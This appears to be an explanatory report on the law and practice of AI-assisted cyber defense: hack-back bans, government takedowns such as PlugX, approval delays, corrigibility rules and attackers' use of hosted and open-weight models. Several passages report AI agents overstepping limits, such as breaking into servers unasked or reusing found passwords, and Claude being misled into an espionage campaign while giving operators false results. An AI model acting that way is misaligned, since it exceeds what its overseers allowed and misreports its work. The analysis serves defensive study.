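Defenders may not enter or change someone else's computer without the owner's consent or a government's authority, even to stop an attack coming from it. The US and Japan have recently given government agencies more freedom to do this, and the US plans to let selected companies do it under federal control.

### The ban on unauthorized access

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. The lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) explain in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that it separately forbids knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Neither offense has an exception for victims. Berris (2020) writes in *Cybercrime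 and the Law*, a report for Congress, that the provisions against hacking "ostensibly" also make it a crime to hack back, meaning to break into the attacker's computer in response. Some doubt remains because courts have rarely ruled on this. Aspen Digital says the prevailing view is that the act bans all private hacking back, but notes that nobody is certain how far the act reaches.

A company that hacks back can also face a lawsuit. According to the law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), the CFAA lets people harmed by a break-in sue whoever carried it out. The most likely plaintiff is a bystander, such as a clinic whose server a gang has taken over to attack a bank.

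The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is just as broad. The security company NCC Group, which campaigns to change it, says the act prohibits all unauthorized access whatever the motive.

Defenders can still do a lot on their own networks, such as blocking an attacker's traffic, disconnecting infected machines and planting decoys. But the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to check that even their decoys don't amount to unauthorized offense. One kind of decoy is a file that sends an alert when somebody opens it. If a thief opens a stolen copy, the defender's file is acting on the thief's computer. A simple alert is probably harmless, but a file that searched the thief's disk would be much harder to defend in court.

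### Who answers for an AI agent

Neither law treats an AI agent as an offender. If a bank's employees tell an agent to break into a server, they are responsible for the break-in, just as if they had used any other hacking tool.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the employees tell the agent only to stop an attack and it breaks into the server without being told to. The main access offense in the US requires intent, and the British one also requires knowledge that the access is unauthorized. An employee who neither wanted nor expected the break-in may therefore have committed no crime. The clinic could still sue the bank for negligence, and the bank would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable if the agent had done the same thing the week before.

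Government approval doesn't remove this problem. Cooper and Chertoff warn companies planning to hack for the US government that an AI agent is, by definition, acting outside government supervision once it gets around its limits. The company could then lose whatever legal protection that supervision gave it.

Operators therefore have good reason to build the legal limit into the agent, both by telling it which machines to leave alone and by restricting which ones it can reach. These restrictions take work to build and can make the agent less useful if they are too tight, but a criminal can leave them out.

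### Striking back, cleaning, patching and watching

Wrecking an attacker's server is the clearest example of what a private defender is forbidden to do. The defender may have identified the wrong machine, and if it is the right one, the attacker may retaliate. Aspen Digital describes a cycle in which each side believes it is defending itself and the risk to innocent parties grows.

Removing malware from a stranger's computer requires unauthorized access, even if the defender means to help. So does patching a flaw in its software before an attacker can use it. The owner's consent makes both lawful. Microsoft can patch millions of Windows machines because their owners have accepted automatic updates. Without that consent, a defender has to find each owner and ask, which may be quick for one clinic but is impractical for thousands of home computers.

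Broad surveillance can affect people whose machines the defender never enters. A bank can generally have an AI system read the traffic on its own network, but it can't tap an internet provider's cables to look for attacks before they arrive. Even a government needs legal authority to do that. Defenders may give up more by obeying this limit as AI improves, because a model can examine far more traffic than human analysts can, but that capacity also makes the surveillance more intrusive.

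### How the FBI removed PlugX

A government can lawfully remove malware from strangers' computers if a court approves. The FBI did this with PlugX, which hackers backed by the Chinese state had put on thousands of Windows computers. PlugX let the hackers copy, move and delete files remotely.

1. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took control of an internet address that infected computers contacted for instructions. PlugX has a built-in command for deleting itself, so Sekoia could have cleaned the computers. It held back because of the legal problems with sending commands to machines it didn't own, and offered the method to governments.
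2. The FBI worked with Sekoia and the French authorities and tested the deletion commands. The Justice Department says the tests showed that the commands worked, did not affect the computers' legitimate functions and did not collect the contents of files.
3. In August 2024, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, which allowed it to delete PlugX from computers in the US.
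4. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. By then, the FBI had removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks.
5. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers. The court had let officials delay public disclosure until January, as The Record reports.

About eleven months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the first US warrant. Restraint accounts for only some of that delay, since the governments also had technical work to do. The FBI spent the next five months removing malware under successive warrants, so that period wasn't a wait for permission.

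It is hard to tell how much of the infection the FBI removed. According to a court filing cited in NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers*, PlugX had interacted with more than 45,000 US internet addresses since September 2023. Dividing the number of computers the FBI cleaned by that figure gives about a tenth, but one computer can use several addresses over that time, so the real share may be much higher.

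PlugX was well suited to court action because the infection lasted for years and the malware came with its own deletion command. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were active for less than five days. A US judge can approve a warrant by telephone within hours, but investigators still need to know which machines to enter and whether their commands are safe.

In January 2024, another court-authorized operation used the same method to disrupt a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers that Russian military intelligence controlled, according to the Justice Department.

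### The worm that tried to help

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. Its author had set it to delete itself in 2004.

To find new machines, Welchia sent so many test messages that it clogged the networks it was supposed to protect. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and a large internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. For several hours in September, it took down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

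Welchia's problems were partly due to bad design. A competent AI system could send fewer messages and avoid the most visible damage. It would still lack information that only the owner has, such as whether a hospital scanner will work after the patch or whether a surgeon is using the computer when it restarts. If something broke, the owner wouldn't know whom to call.

Welchia shows that an unauthorized repair can do harm even when the intentions are good and the patch works, which is why the FBI's testing of the PlugX commands mattered. But one bad case can't show that such repairs do more harm than good overall, and nobody knows how much damage Welchia prevented by removing Blaster.

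The FBI has been careful about repairs even when it has a warrant. In April 2021, it removed back doors that hackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft email servers, but didn't patch the flaws they had used to get in. This avoided the risk of a patch breaking something, but it also left unpatched servers open to another break-in.

### US proposals to hack back

Some members of Congress have wanted for years to let victims of cyberattacks hack their attackers. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* reports that Congress has twice declined to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) through the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, over concerns about misidentifying attackers, harming foreign relations and giving companies immunity.

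More recent bills would revive letters of marque, the licenses that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in August 2025, would let the president issue them against people involved in cybercrime. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported in early 2026 that Congress had taken no action on the bill. Security leaders told Bloomberg Government that private attacks on criminals could disrupt investigations and harm victims again.

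In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (2026). In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), Lee describes "digital privateers" who would raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. Both letters-of-marque bills will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

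Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June that a Senate committee had proposed something narrower, a trial in which civilian contractors would break into systems under the direction of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and cyber defense force. The contractors would only gain access to the systems. Some experts feared reprisals against civilian infrastructure. The House and Senate still had to agree on a defense bill at that point.

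The president has gone further without a new law. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of August 12, orders a program in which vetted US companies will spy on foreign criminal groups' computers and disrupt them. A director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security must both review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has accidentally accessed a computer in the US must stop and report it.

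Cooper and Chertoff say this is closer to ordinary defense contracting than to letting companies hack back freely. The program appears to rely on a CFAA exemption for lawfully authorized activities of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. No court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a company working for such an agency. The exemption also can't protect the company from foreign law. Cooley points out that an employee could follow a US contract exactly and still commit a crime in the country where the server is located.

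DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on October 15 that the government was preparing to appoint the program's leaders but had not settled how to pay or protect the companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects that executives at companies large enough to make a difference will stay away because the legal and operational risks are so poorly defined.

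If the program works, it will allow some operations that are now forbidden, but they will be slow. Suppose a gang attacks a bank from a server the gang owns abroad. The bank could give its evidence to a participating company, which would propose an operation and wait for approval. That might stop an attack next month, but probably not a transfer leaving the bank in ten minutes. If the gang is using a US clinic's server instead, the program must first obtain any further authorization the law requires, such as a warrant.

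### Japan and the UK

Japan has given new powers to the state rather than to companies. Its active cyber defense law, enacted in May 2025, lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces enter a suspected attacker's server and delete harmful programs once they see signs of a serious attack (Jiji Press, *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*, 2026). They could begin these operations on October 1, 2026. Until then, Japan had mostly responded after discovering damage, according to TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026).

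The surveillance half of the law, which lets the government collect and act on communications data, takes effect on November 23, 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, Japan can disrupt an attacker's server but is less able to find it in advance. The law covers both domestic and foreign traffic, even in peacetime, and critics worry that it will violate the secrecy of communications guaranteed by Japan's constitution.

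The UK is considering a smaller change that would protect researchers who look for flaws. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised them a legal defense if they follow certain safeguards. The promise covers finding and reporting flaws, but not breaking into a server to delete the attacker's tools.

In May 2026, the government said it would include the reform in its National Security Bill. The promised defense was not yet law. The Record quoted Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, as calling it "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. One industry critic told Computer Weekly that discouraging British defenders from using AI to find flaws widens the gap between them and attackers who already do so.

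The UK case is the easiest of these to support. A researcher who finds a vulnerability and tells the owner can do some harm by testing it carelessly, but far less than a company that destroys a server. A legal defense with safeguards could remove a disadvantage the law imposes on defenders while keeping most of the protection for owners. Letters of marque would remove much more of that protection.

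### What eleven months of vaccine testing bought

Defenders in other fields also have to wait before they act. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and two days later Moderna and US government researchers settled on the design of a vaccine. US regulators authorized it on December 18, 340 days after the design was settled. An attacker who releases a pathogen doesn't have to test whether it is safe or effective first.

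Restraint accounted for only part of those 340 days. Moderna needed much of the first 63 days to make and check a batch for its first trial, which began on March 16. The remaining 277 days were mostly human trials and review. Even without the trials, most people would have waited months for a dose, because Moderna had to expand its factories before it could make enough. Its manufacturers did part of this work during the trials, so testing delayed vaccination by less than 277 days for most people.

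The trials showed that the vaccine worked. In the last and largest trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill with COVID-19, an efficacy of 94.1%. The first trial helped Moderna choose a dose, since the highest of the three doses tested caused more severe reactions. Nobody could have predicted these results from the vaccine's design. The German company CureVac also made a messenger RNA vaccine, which was found in 2021 to be only about 48% effective.

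Even a defender who cared only about winning would have wanted some of this testing, to make sure the vaccine worked. Repealing a law wouldn't remove that part of the delay, because it comes from having to help people, which is harder than hurting them.

Other parts of the vaccine's development were closer to pure restraint. The large trial had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in ordinary life. Researchers could have got an answer from fewer people by infecting volunteers on purpose, but many considered this unethical when doctors had no reliable treatment. Regulators then took 18 days to review Moderna's application while COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The review let independent experts check for mistakes and gave the public a reason to trust the vaccine, but it is much less clear that it needed to take 18 days.

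### One hand tied

Most of the limits described here protect third parties, who have done nothing to lose that protection, so holding defenders to them is not unfair just because attackers break them. The clinic's claim to its server and its patients' claim to their records are just as strong when a gang ignores them. Limits can also protect the attackers themselves, and those limits are harder to justify.

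In September 1999, the Supreme Court of Israel ruled that the country's security service had no legal authority to shake terrorism suspects violently or tie them in painful positions during interrogation. The state had argued that these methods had prevented bombings. The court's president, Aharon Barak, wrote that "a democracy must often fight with one hand tied behind its back." He added that it still has the upper hand, because the rule of law and individual liberty are part of its security and make it stronger.

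British campaigners use the same image to argue for fewer limits. In CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, a spokesperson says nobody can expect security professionals to defend the country "with one hand tied behind their backs." The two positions are compatible, because a ban on torture protects the person being interrogated, while a law that deters a researcher from reporting a flaw may protect nobody, including the owner of the flawed computer. Barak's argument supports accepting a disadvantage only when the limit that causes it protects someone.

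The most serious objection to the judgment is that Barak may be wrong that a democracy has the upper hand. His claim is partly a prediction, and if it fails, people who never agreed to the risk will die because the state kept to the principle. Even if the rule of law makes the country stronger in the long run, that is no comfort to the victims of a bombing.

The strength of this objection depends on how bad a defeat would be. A company that loses data to criminals in 2026 can usually recover, and a country can survive many such losses while it improves its defenses. With general AI, a single defeat might be permanent. In that case, the long-run benefits of restraint would be worth little, because the defenders might not survive to receive them.

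The court allowed an interrogator who used force to stop an imminent bombing to plead necessity if prosecutors later charged him, and the judges might excuse him. But the security service couldn't treat this possible excuse as general permission in advance, which only parliament could grant. Israeli human rights groups say interrogators have since relied on this defense to continue abusing suspects, and that hardly any have been prosecuted.

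The exception is even harder to apply to AI. A person who breaks the law in an emergency makes one decision and can answer for it in court, whereas a developer that trains a model to break the law in emergencies gives advance permission to every copy of the model, including copies that will see an emergency where there is none. A safer approach is for legislators to decide beforehand which officials can authorize which drastic actions, as Japan has done for actions against attackers' servers, and for the AI system to act only on those officials' orders.

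## How much does human approval slow defense down?

A defender that waits for a person's approval can lose to an attack that spreads within minutes, but the wait matters little against one that takes days. People also blame approval for delays with other causes, such as a shortage of staff or the danger of changing a system while customers are using it.

### What corrigibility requires in practice

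A security team that wants a corrigible AI agent needs it to stop when told, stay within its assigned machines and tasks, and ask before doing anything with serious consequences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on such agents in August 2026. Technology consultant Heaton (2026) explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that organizations should first decide how much freedom an agent needs. It can suggest actions for a person to carry out, act once a person approves each step, or act alone. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* says organizations should also be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent misbehaves.

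Having to obey stop commands barely slows an AI defender until someone gives one. Stopping may then leave a job half done, with new passwords on some servers and stolen ones still working on others. The team also has to protect the shutdown control, because an intruder who reached it could switch off the defense.

Staying in scope slows defense down more. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent ordered to remove malware from 50 servers might clean 49 but have no password for the last one. If it then found an administrator's password in an old file, under the draft code it should leave that password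 alone and report that it couldn't clean the server, which would stay infected until a person dealt with it.

The rule targets a common failure. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials. An agent that borrows a password to clean a server is doing something similar for a better reason, but its operator can't count on the reason always being good.

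Nobody knows yet how much Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models will hinder defenders or how well models will follow it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of its release. The 37-page document should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

The requirement that adds waiting time is asking for human approval before consequential steps. Dave Chismon of the NCSC has made the best-known case that defenders can't do without that approval.

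### Chismon's argument

Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, begins the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's questions, such as whether an exploit works or how to avoid detection, have clear answers. If the exploit works, the attacker is in, and if the malware "calls home", it is running. An AI agent can therefore try something, see whether it worked and try again, with no person involved.

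Defenders often get no clear signal of whether an action worked. A quiet week after a firewall change may mean that the change stopped an attacker, that nobody attacked, or that an attacker got in unnoticed, and an agent that can't tell which of these happened can't correct itself.

Mistakes also do more harm to the defender, who works on the live systems it is trying to protect, whereas a failed attack may simply achieve nothing. Martin relays two examples from Chismon: a patch that takes down the VPN (the private connection that staff use from outside the office) and a firewall rule that breaks part of the business. Either could cause the outage that the defender was trying to prevent. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a defender, except that they could reprimand only the defender.

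Because success is hard to measure and a mistake can do so much damage, he concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Defenders therefore can't use AI as freely as attackers do.

A test of AI-written patches supports the claim about missing signals. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models repair six serious, complicated flaws. Few of the patches met the standard for success, which was to close every known attack route without introducing errors into the software's behavior. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the underlying fault. An automated system that relied on those tests would have recorded those patches as successes.

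The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, used the versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that verified defenders get, so the filters on the public versions don't explain the failures. But they chose difficult flaws, and both companies have released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that passing a test doesn't prove a repair is safe, but weaker evidence about how often models available in December 2026 get repairs wrong.

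Chismon's contrast is less sharp for some other tasks. A defender who disconnects a laptop can immediately see whether it has left the network, while an attacker can tell that an exploit worked but not always whether somebody noticed. His premises also don't show that a person must weigh each action, because a person could weigh a whole class of actions once, in advance, and answer for that decision. Chismon accepts some automation and suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarize reports on new threats for human analysts.

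Martin expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defense struggles to keep up. In September, he noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attacking may be easier for AI than defending, even if attackers have not yet made full use of it.

### Rules and live systems

Chismon's argument covers both delay from approval rules and delay from having live systems to protect, which are easy to confuse. The second kind would remain even if a defender abolished every rule.

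A bank might require a committee to approve every firewall change, and the committee might meet only on Thursdays. If an attack begins on a Friday and checking the change takes two hours, the approval rule adds nearly six days to the response. Abolishing the committee would remove that delay, but someone would still need two hours to check whether the change would cut off the cash machines.

Criminals face the same problem when they maintain their own systems. A ransomware gang that patches its payment site risks taking it offline and losing money, even though no law or ethical code restrains the gang. The same gang can attack a hospital quickly because it doesn't care what breaks.

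The delay caused by restraint is therefore only the time that approval adds beyond what a careful defender would take anyway. In the bank's case, that is nearly six days if the committee waits for its meeting, and no time if approval involves only the two-hour check.

*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) gives the NCSC's examples of what holds defenders back, including getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to take a system offline for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break. Heaton says none of these is a technical problem. That is true of the budget, but uncertainty about what a change will break is partly technical. An AI system could trace which programs use a connection, or try the change on a copy of the network, and give the person approving it a better reason to say yes.

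The remedies differ too. Heaton points out that a director can settle some approvals in an afternoon, but making live systems safer to change takes engineering, such as keeping backups and a spare server that can take over. A company that drops its approval rules without doing that work will act faster and cause more of its own outages.

### Winning the race

Whether a delay matters depends on the attacker's speed. A defender can contain an intruder on the first machine if

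detection time + decision time + action time < the time the intruder needs to spread.

Detection time and the intruder's time both start when the intruder gets in. The defender decides what to do after detection, then acts. Suppose an intruder needs 30 minutes to get from an employee's laptop to the company's servers. The defender's AI system detects the break-in after 5 minutes, a manager takes 40 minutes to approve cutting the laptop off from the network, and the system needs 1 minute to do it. The laptop is cut off after 46 minutes, which is 16 minutes too late. If the manager had approved this kind of isolation in advance, the system would cut the laptop off after 6 minutes, before the intruder reached the servers.

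| | Manager approves during the attack | Manager approved in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decide | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Act | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 46 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Intruder needs | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Result | 16 minutes too late | 24 minutes to spare |

In the first version, the company would lose even with a model that detected and acted instantly, because the 40-minute decision alone takes too long. If approval took 20 minutes, the total would be 26 minutes and the company would win with a person still making the decision. Some of the 40 minutes may be spent finding someone who is awake and has the authority to decide, so a staff rota might save more time than a better model.

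Waiting for approval changes the result only when the intruder needs between 6 and 46 minutes to spread. The company can contain a slower intruder even if it waits, while a faster one spreads before even the automatic response can stop it. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, 20 spread in under 6 minutes, 30 take between 6 and 46 minutes, and 50 take longer. The company contains 50 of them if it waits for approval and 80 if it approves isolation in advance.

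As attackers speed up, more intrusions move from the slow group into the middle one, where waiting for approval lets the attacker succeed. An intruder working at the pace of the agents that broke into Hugging Face would take about 110 actions during a 40-minute wait. If attackers keep getting faster, many will eventually need less than 6 minutes, and the company will be too slow to stop them even without the approval step.

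Some attacks spread faster than humans could approve a response even before AI agents existed. In May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry spread on its own between computers and networks, reaching an estimated 3 million to 16 million machines, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Organizations that had installed the patch didn't have to detect WannaCry quickly or approve anything during the outbreak, because it could no longer use that flaw to enter their machines.

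A person who approves an automatic response in advance is still responsible for it. A building owner who installs sprinklers has decided that water damage is better than a fire, and nobody has to call the owner when a fire starts. But sprinklers sometimes go off by mistake, and automatic isolation will too. If the system wrongly cuts off 20 laptops a month and each employee loses an hour, the company loses 20 hours of work a month in exchange for a faster response. It would probably accept that for laptops, but it might not for the server that takes customers' payments, where an hour of mistaken isolation could cost more than many of the attacks.

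### Five tests for automating an action

The NCSC's post gives defenders five tests for judging which actions are safe to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Taking those words in their ordinary sense, the tests might apply as follows to isolating one office laptop and to installing an urgent patch on the company's VPN.

| Test | Isolate one office laptop | Patch the company's VPN |
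|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the action touch? | One machine | Everyone who works remotely |
| Impact: how bad is a mistake? | One person loses some working time | Hundreds of people may be unable to work |
| Criticality: how important is the system? | Usually low | High |
| Predictability: is the result known in advance? | Yes, the laptop loses its connection | Less so, since it depends on the company's settings |
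| Reversibility: how easily can staff undo it? | They reconnect the laptop | They may have to restore an older version, perhaps without remote access |

Isolating the laptop passes all five tests, so a company could reasonably let an AI agent do it without asking. The VPN patch does badly on all five, so a person should approve it. The answers depend on the machine as well as the action. Isolating a computer that displays patients' heart rates is as predictable as isolating an office laptop, but the impact and criticality are far higher.

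An action that is safe once can also be unsafe when repeated many times. An attacker who learns that the agent isolates any laptop with signs of infection could fake those signs on 500 laptops and make the agent shut the company down. The company could limit the agent to ten isolations an hour and require a person's approval for more. An attacker could still use up the ten on decoys, but a person would have to review the eleventh.

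All five tests measure the danger of acting, but a defender also has to consider the danger of waiting. If criminals are already using the VPN's flaw to break in, a day spent testing the patch may be worse than an hour without remote access. The timing condition helps here because it shows how long the company can safely deliberate. The company could also test in advance how to restore the old version, which would improve the patch's score on reversibility.

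### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

While Chismon was warning that defenders can't rely on AI agents yet, his own agency was planning a national defense built on them. Cyber Shield would use such agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. Futurescot lists six capabilities that the project needs:

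- reliable, explainable AI that owners can trust to make safe changes in real time
- agents that each organization controls but that can cooperate in national operations
- automated discovery and repair of flaws by red and blue agents
- detection and response that organizations coordinate by sharing what they see as it happens
- national scanning of important UK networks and web domains to find out what is exposed
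- automatic protection on a national scale, such as quickly blocking web domains known to be malicious

The first item is the problem Chismon describes as unsolved. The agency says some of the capabilities need more research, and it plans to publish a research agenda on AI for cyber defense as part of the project. Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, wants the national capability to be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*.

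Some parts could work much sooner than others. Blocking a malicious domain nationwide has enormous reach, but the effect is predictable and officials can reverse it quickly. Letting an agent rewrite a power station's control settings has less reach but is far more dangerous. Leaving each organization in control of its own agents respects the legal limit on entering other people's machines, but a national response could then be as slow as the slowest owner's approval, unless owners approve certain actions in advance.

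### When permission isn't the bottleneck

Defenders can also be slow when nobody is stopping them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which the company and its partners use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, and tracks these reports in a public ledger.

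The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on November 2. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives its count:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

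By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The true share is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the review, found that Anthropic's separate dashboard showed 629 findings with a published fix, including the 217. That would be about 12% of the reports.

The same difference affects the review's most striking comparison. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 published fixes in September. By that measure, the number rose by 208 rather than 15. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but by Anthropic's own figures,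 discovery was still far ahead of repair.

No law stops maintainers from fixing their own code, but reports of flaws are useful only if someone has time to act on them. The ledger includes about 30,000 more findings only in a total, because Anthropic has people check findings before it reports them. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

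This review is a form of human approval, and Anthropic has tried skipping it by sending nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The reports went out sooner, but the delay shifted to the maintainers, who had to do the checking and had less time to spare. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he analyzed, 19 were not security flaws, 6 were minor flaws and 9 still needed a decision.

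Delay is risky even when no attack is under way, because somebody else may find the same flaw. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. But the harm so far looks small, since VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

Companies that fix their own software have done better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Like Stenberg, these companies had the legal right to repair their own code, but they also had paid engineers who knew the code and could work on repairs full time.

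## How free are attackers in practice?

Attackers have fewer limits than defenders, but they usually have to choose between the strongest AI and AI that nobody monitors. Companies that host the best models watch for misuse and ban the attackers they catch. Nobody monitors an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine, but such models are about four to seven months behind the best ones. Very few attackers could train a leading model themselves.

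### Attackers who use hosted models

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

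Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including searching networks for flaws, writing exploits, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. The operators got it to cooperate by misleading it about who they were and what the work was for. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

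GTG-1002 therefore waited for human approval too, although no law or company policy required it. One reason may be that Claude often gave its operators false information. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now that models are much stronger. An attacker can also drop the approval step as soon as it stops being useful, without asking a board or a regulator.

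Anthropic noticed the attack and, over the next ten days, traced the operation, banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The group's spying may have continued after the bans. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams, who might not have needed Claude.

Saxe expected monitoring to drive attackers away from hosted models, but many still use them. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers dozens of groups it tracks. Google found that underground services such as Xanthorox, advertised as independent models, rely on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Criminals who were satisfied with unmonitored models would have little reason to risk a ban. But a provider sees only the attackers who use its own models, so these reports can't show how many others have left.

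Some attackers use both hosted and local models. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a server on which Google found an attack program called exploit_agent, connected to several leading models and several that ran locally. An operator with both could keep the most incriminating work on the local models, leaving the hosted models' providers with less to detect.

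### Attackers who run open-weight models

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a machine with no internet connection, where no provider can monitor or ban them. Forkast makes this point about Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The open models that give attackers this freedom are weaker than the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, puts them four to seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was six to ten months at the start of 2025.

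Hardware is another limit. Kimi K3's trained parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An attacker using chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centers, would need 18 of them just to hold the model. Renting the chips is much cheaper than buying them, but it gives another company the attacker's payment details and a chance to notice what the attacker is doing. A smaller model avoids the problem, and Schneier argues that a good harness can make up for much of the difference in capability.

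The lag protects defenders only to the extent that they fix flaws before it ends. If a new closed model can find flaws that earlier models missed, defenders have roughly four to seven months to fix them before anyone can download a model that finds the same ones. After about seven months of Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed at most about 12% of the flaws reported to them, though many of the reports were recent. At that rate, many of the flaws will still be unfixed when attackers can find them with open-weight models.

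AISI warns against taking comfort from the gap, because the hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." A provider can restrict a hosted model the same day it discovers a dangerous ability, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Removing hacking material before release

Since attackers can strip refusals out of an open-weight model, a developer might try to release one that lacks the knowledge needed for cyberattacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training before the open release.

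According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became better at exploiting flaws as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

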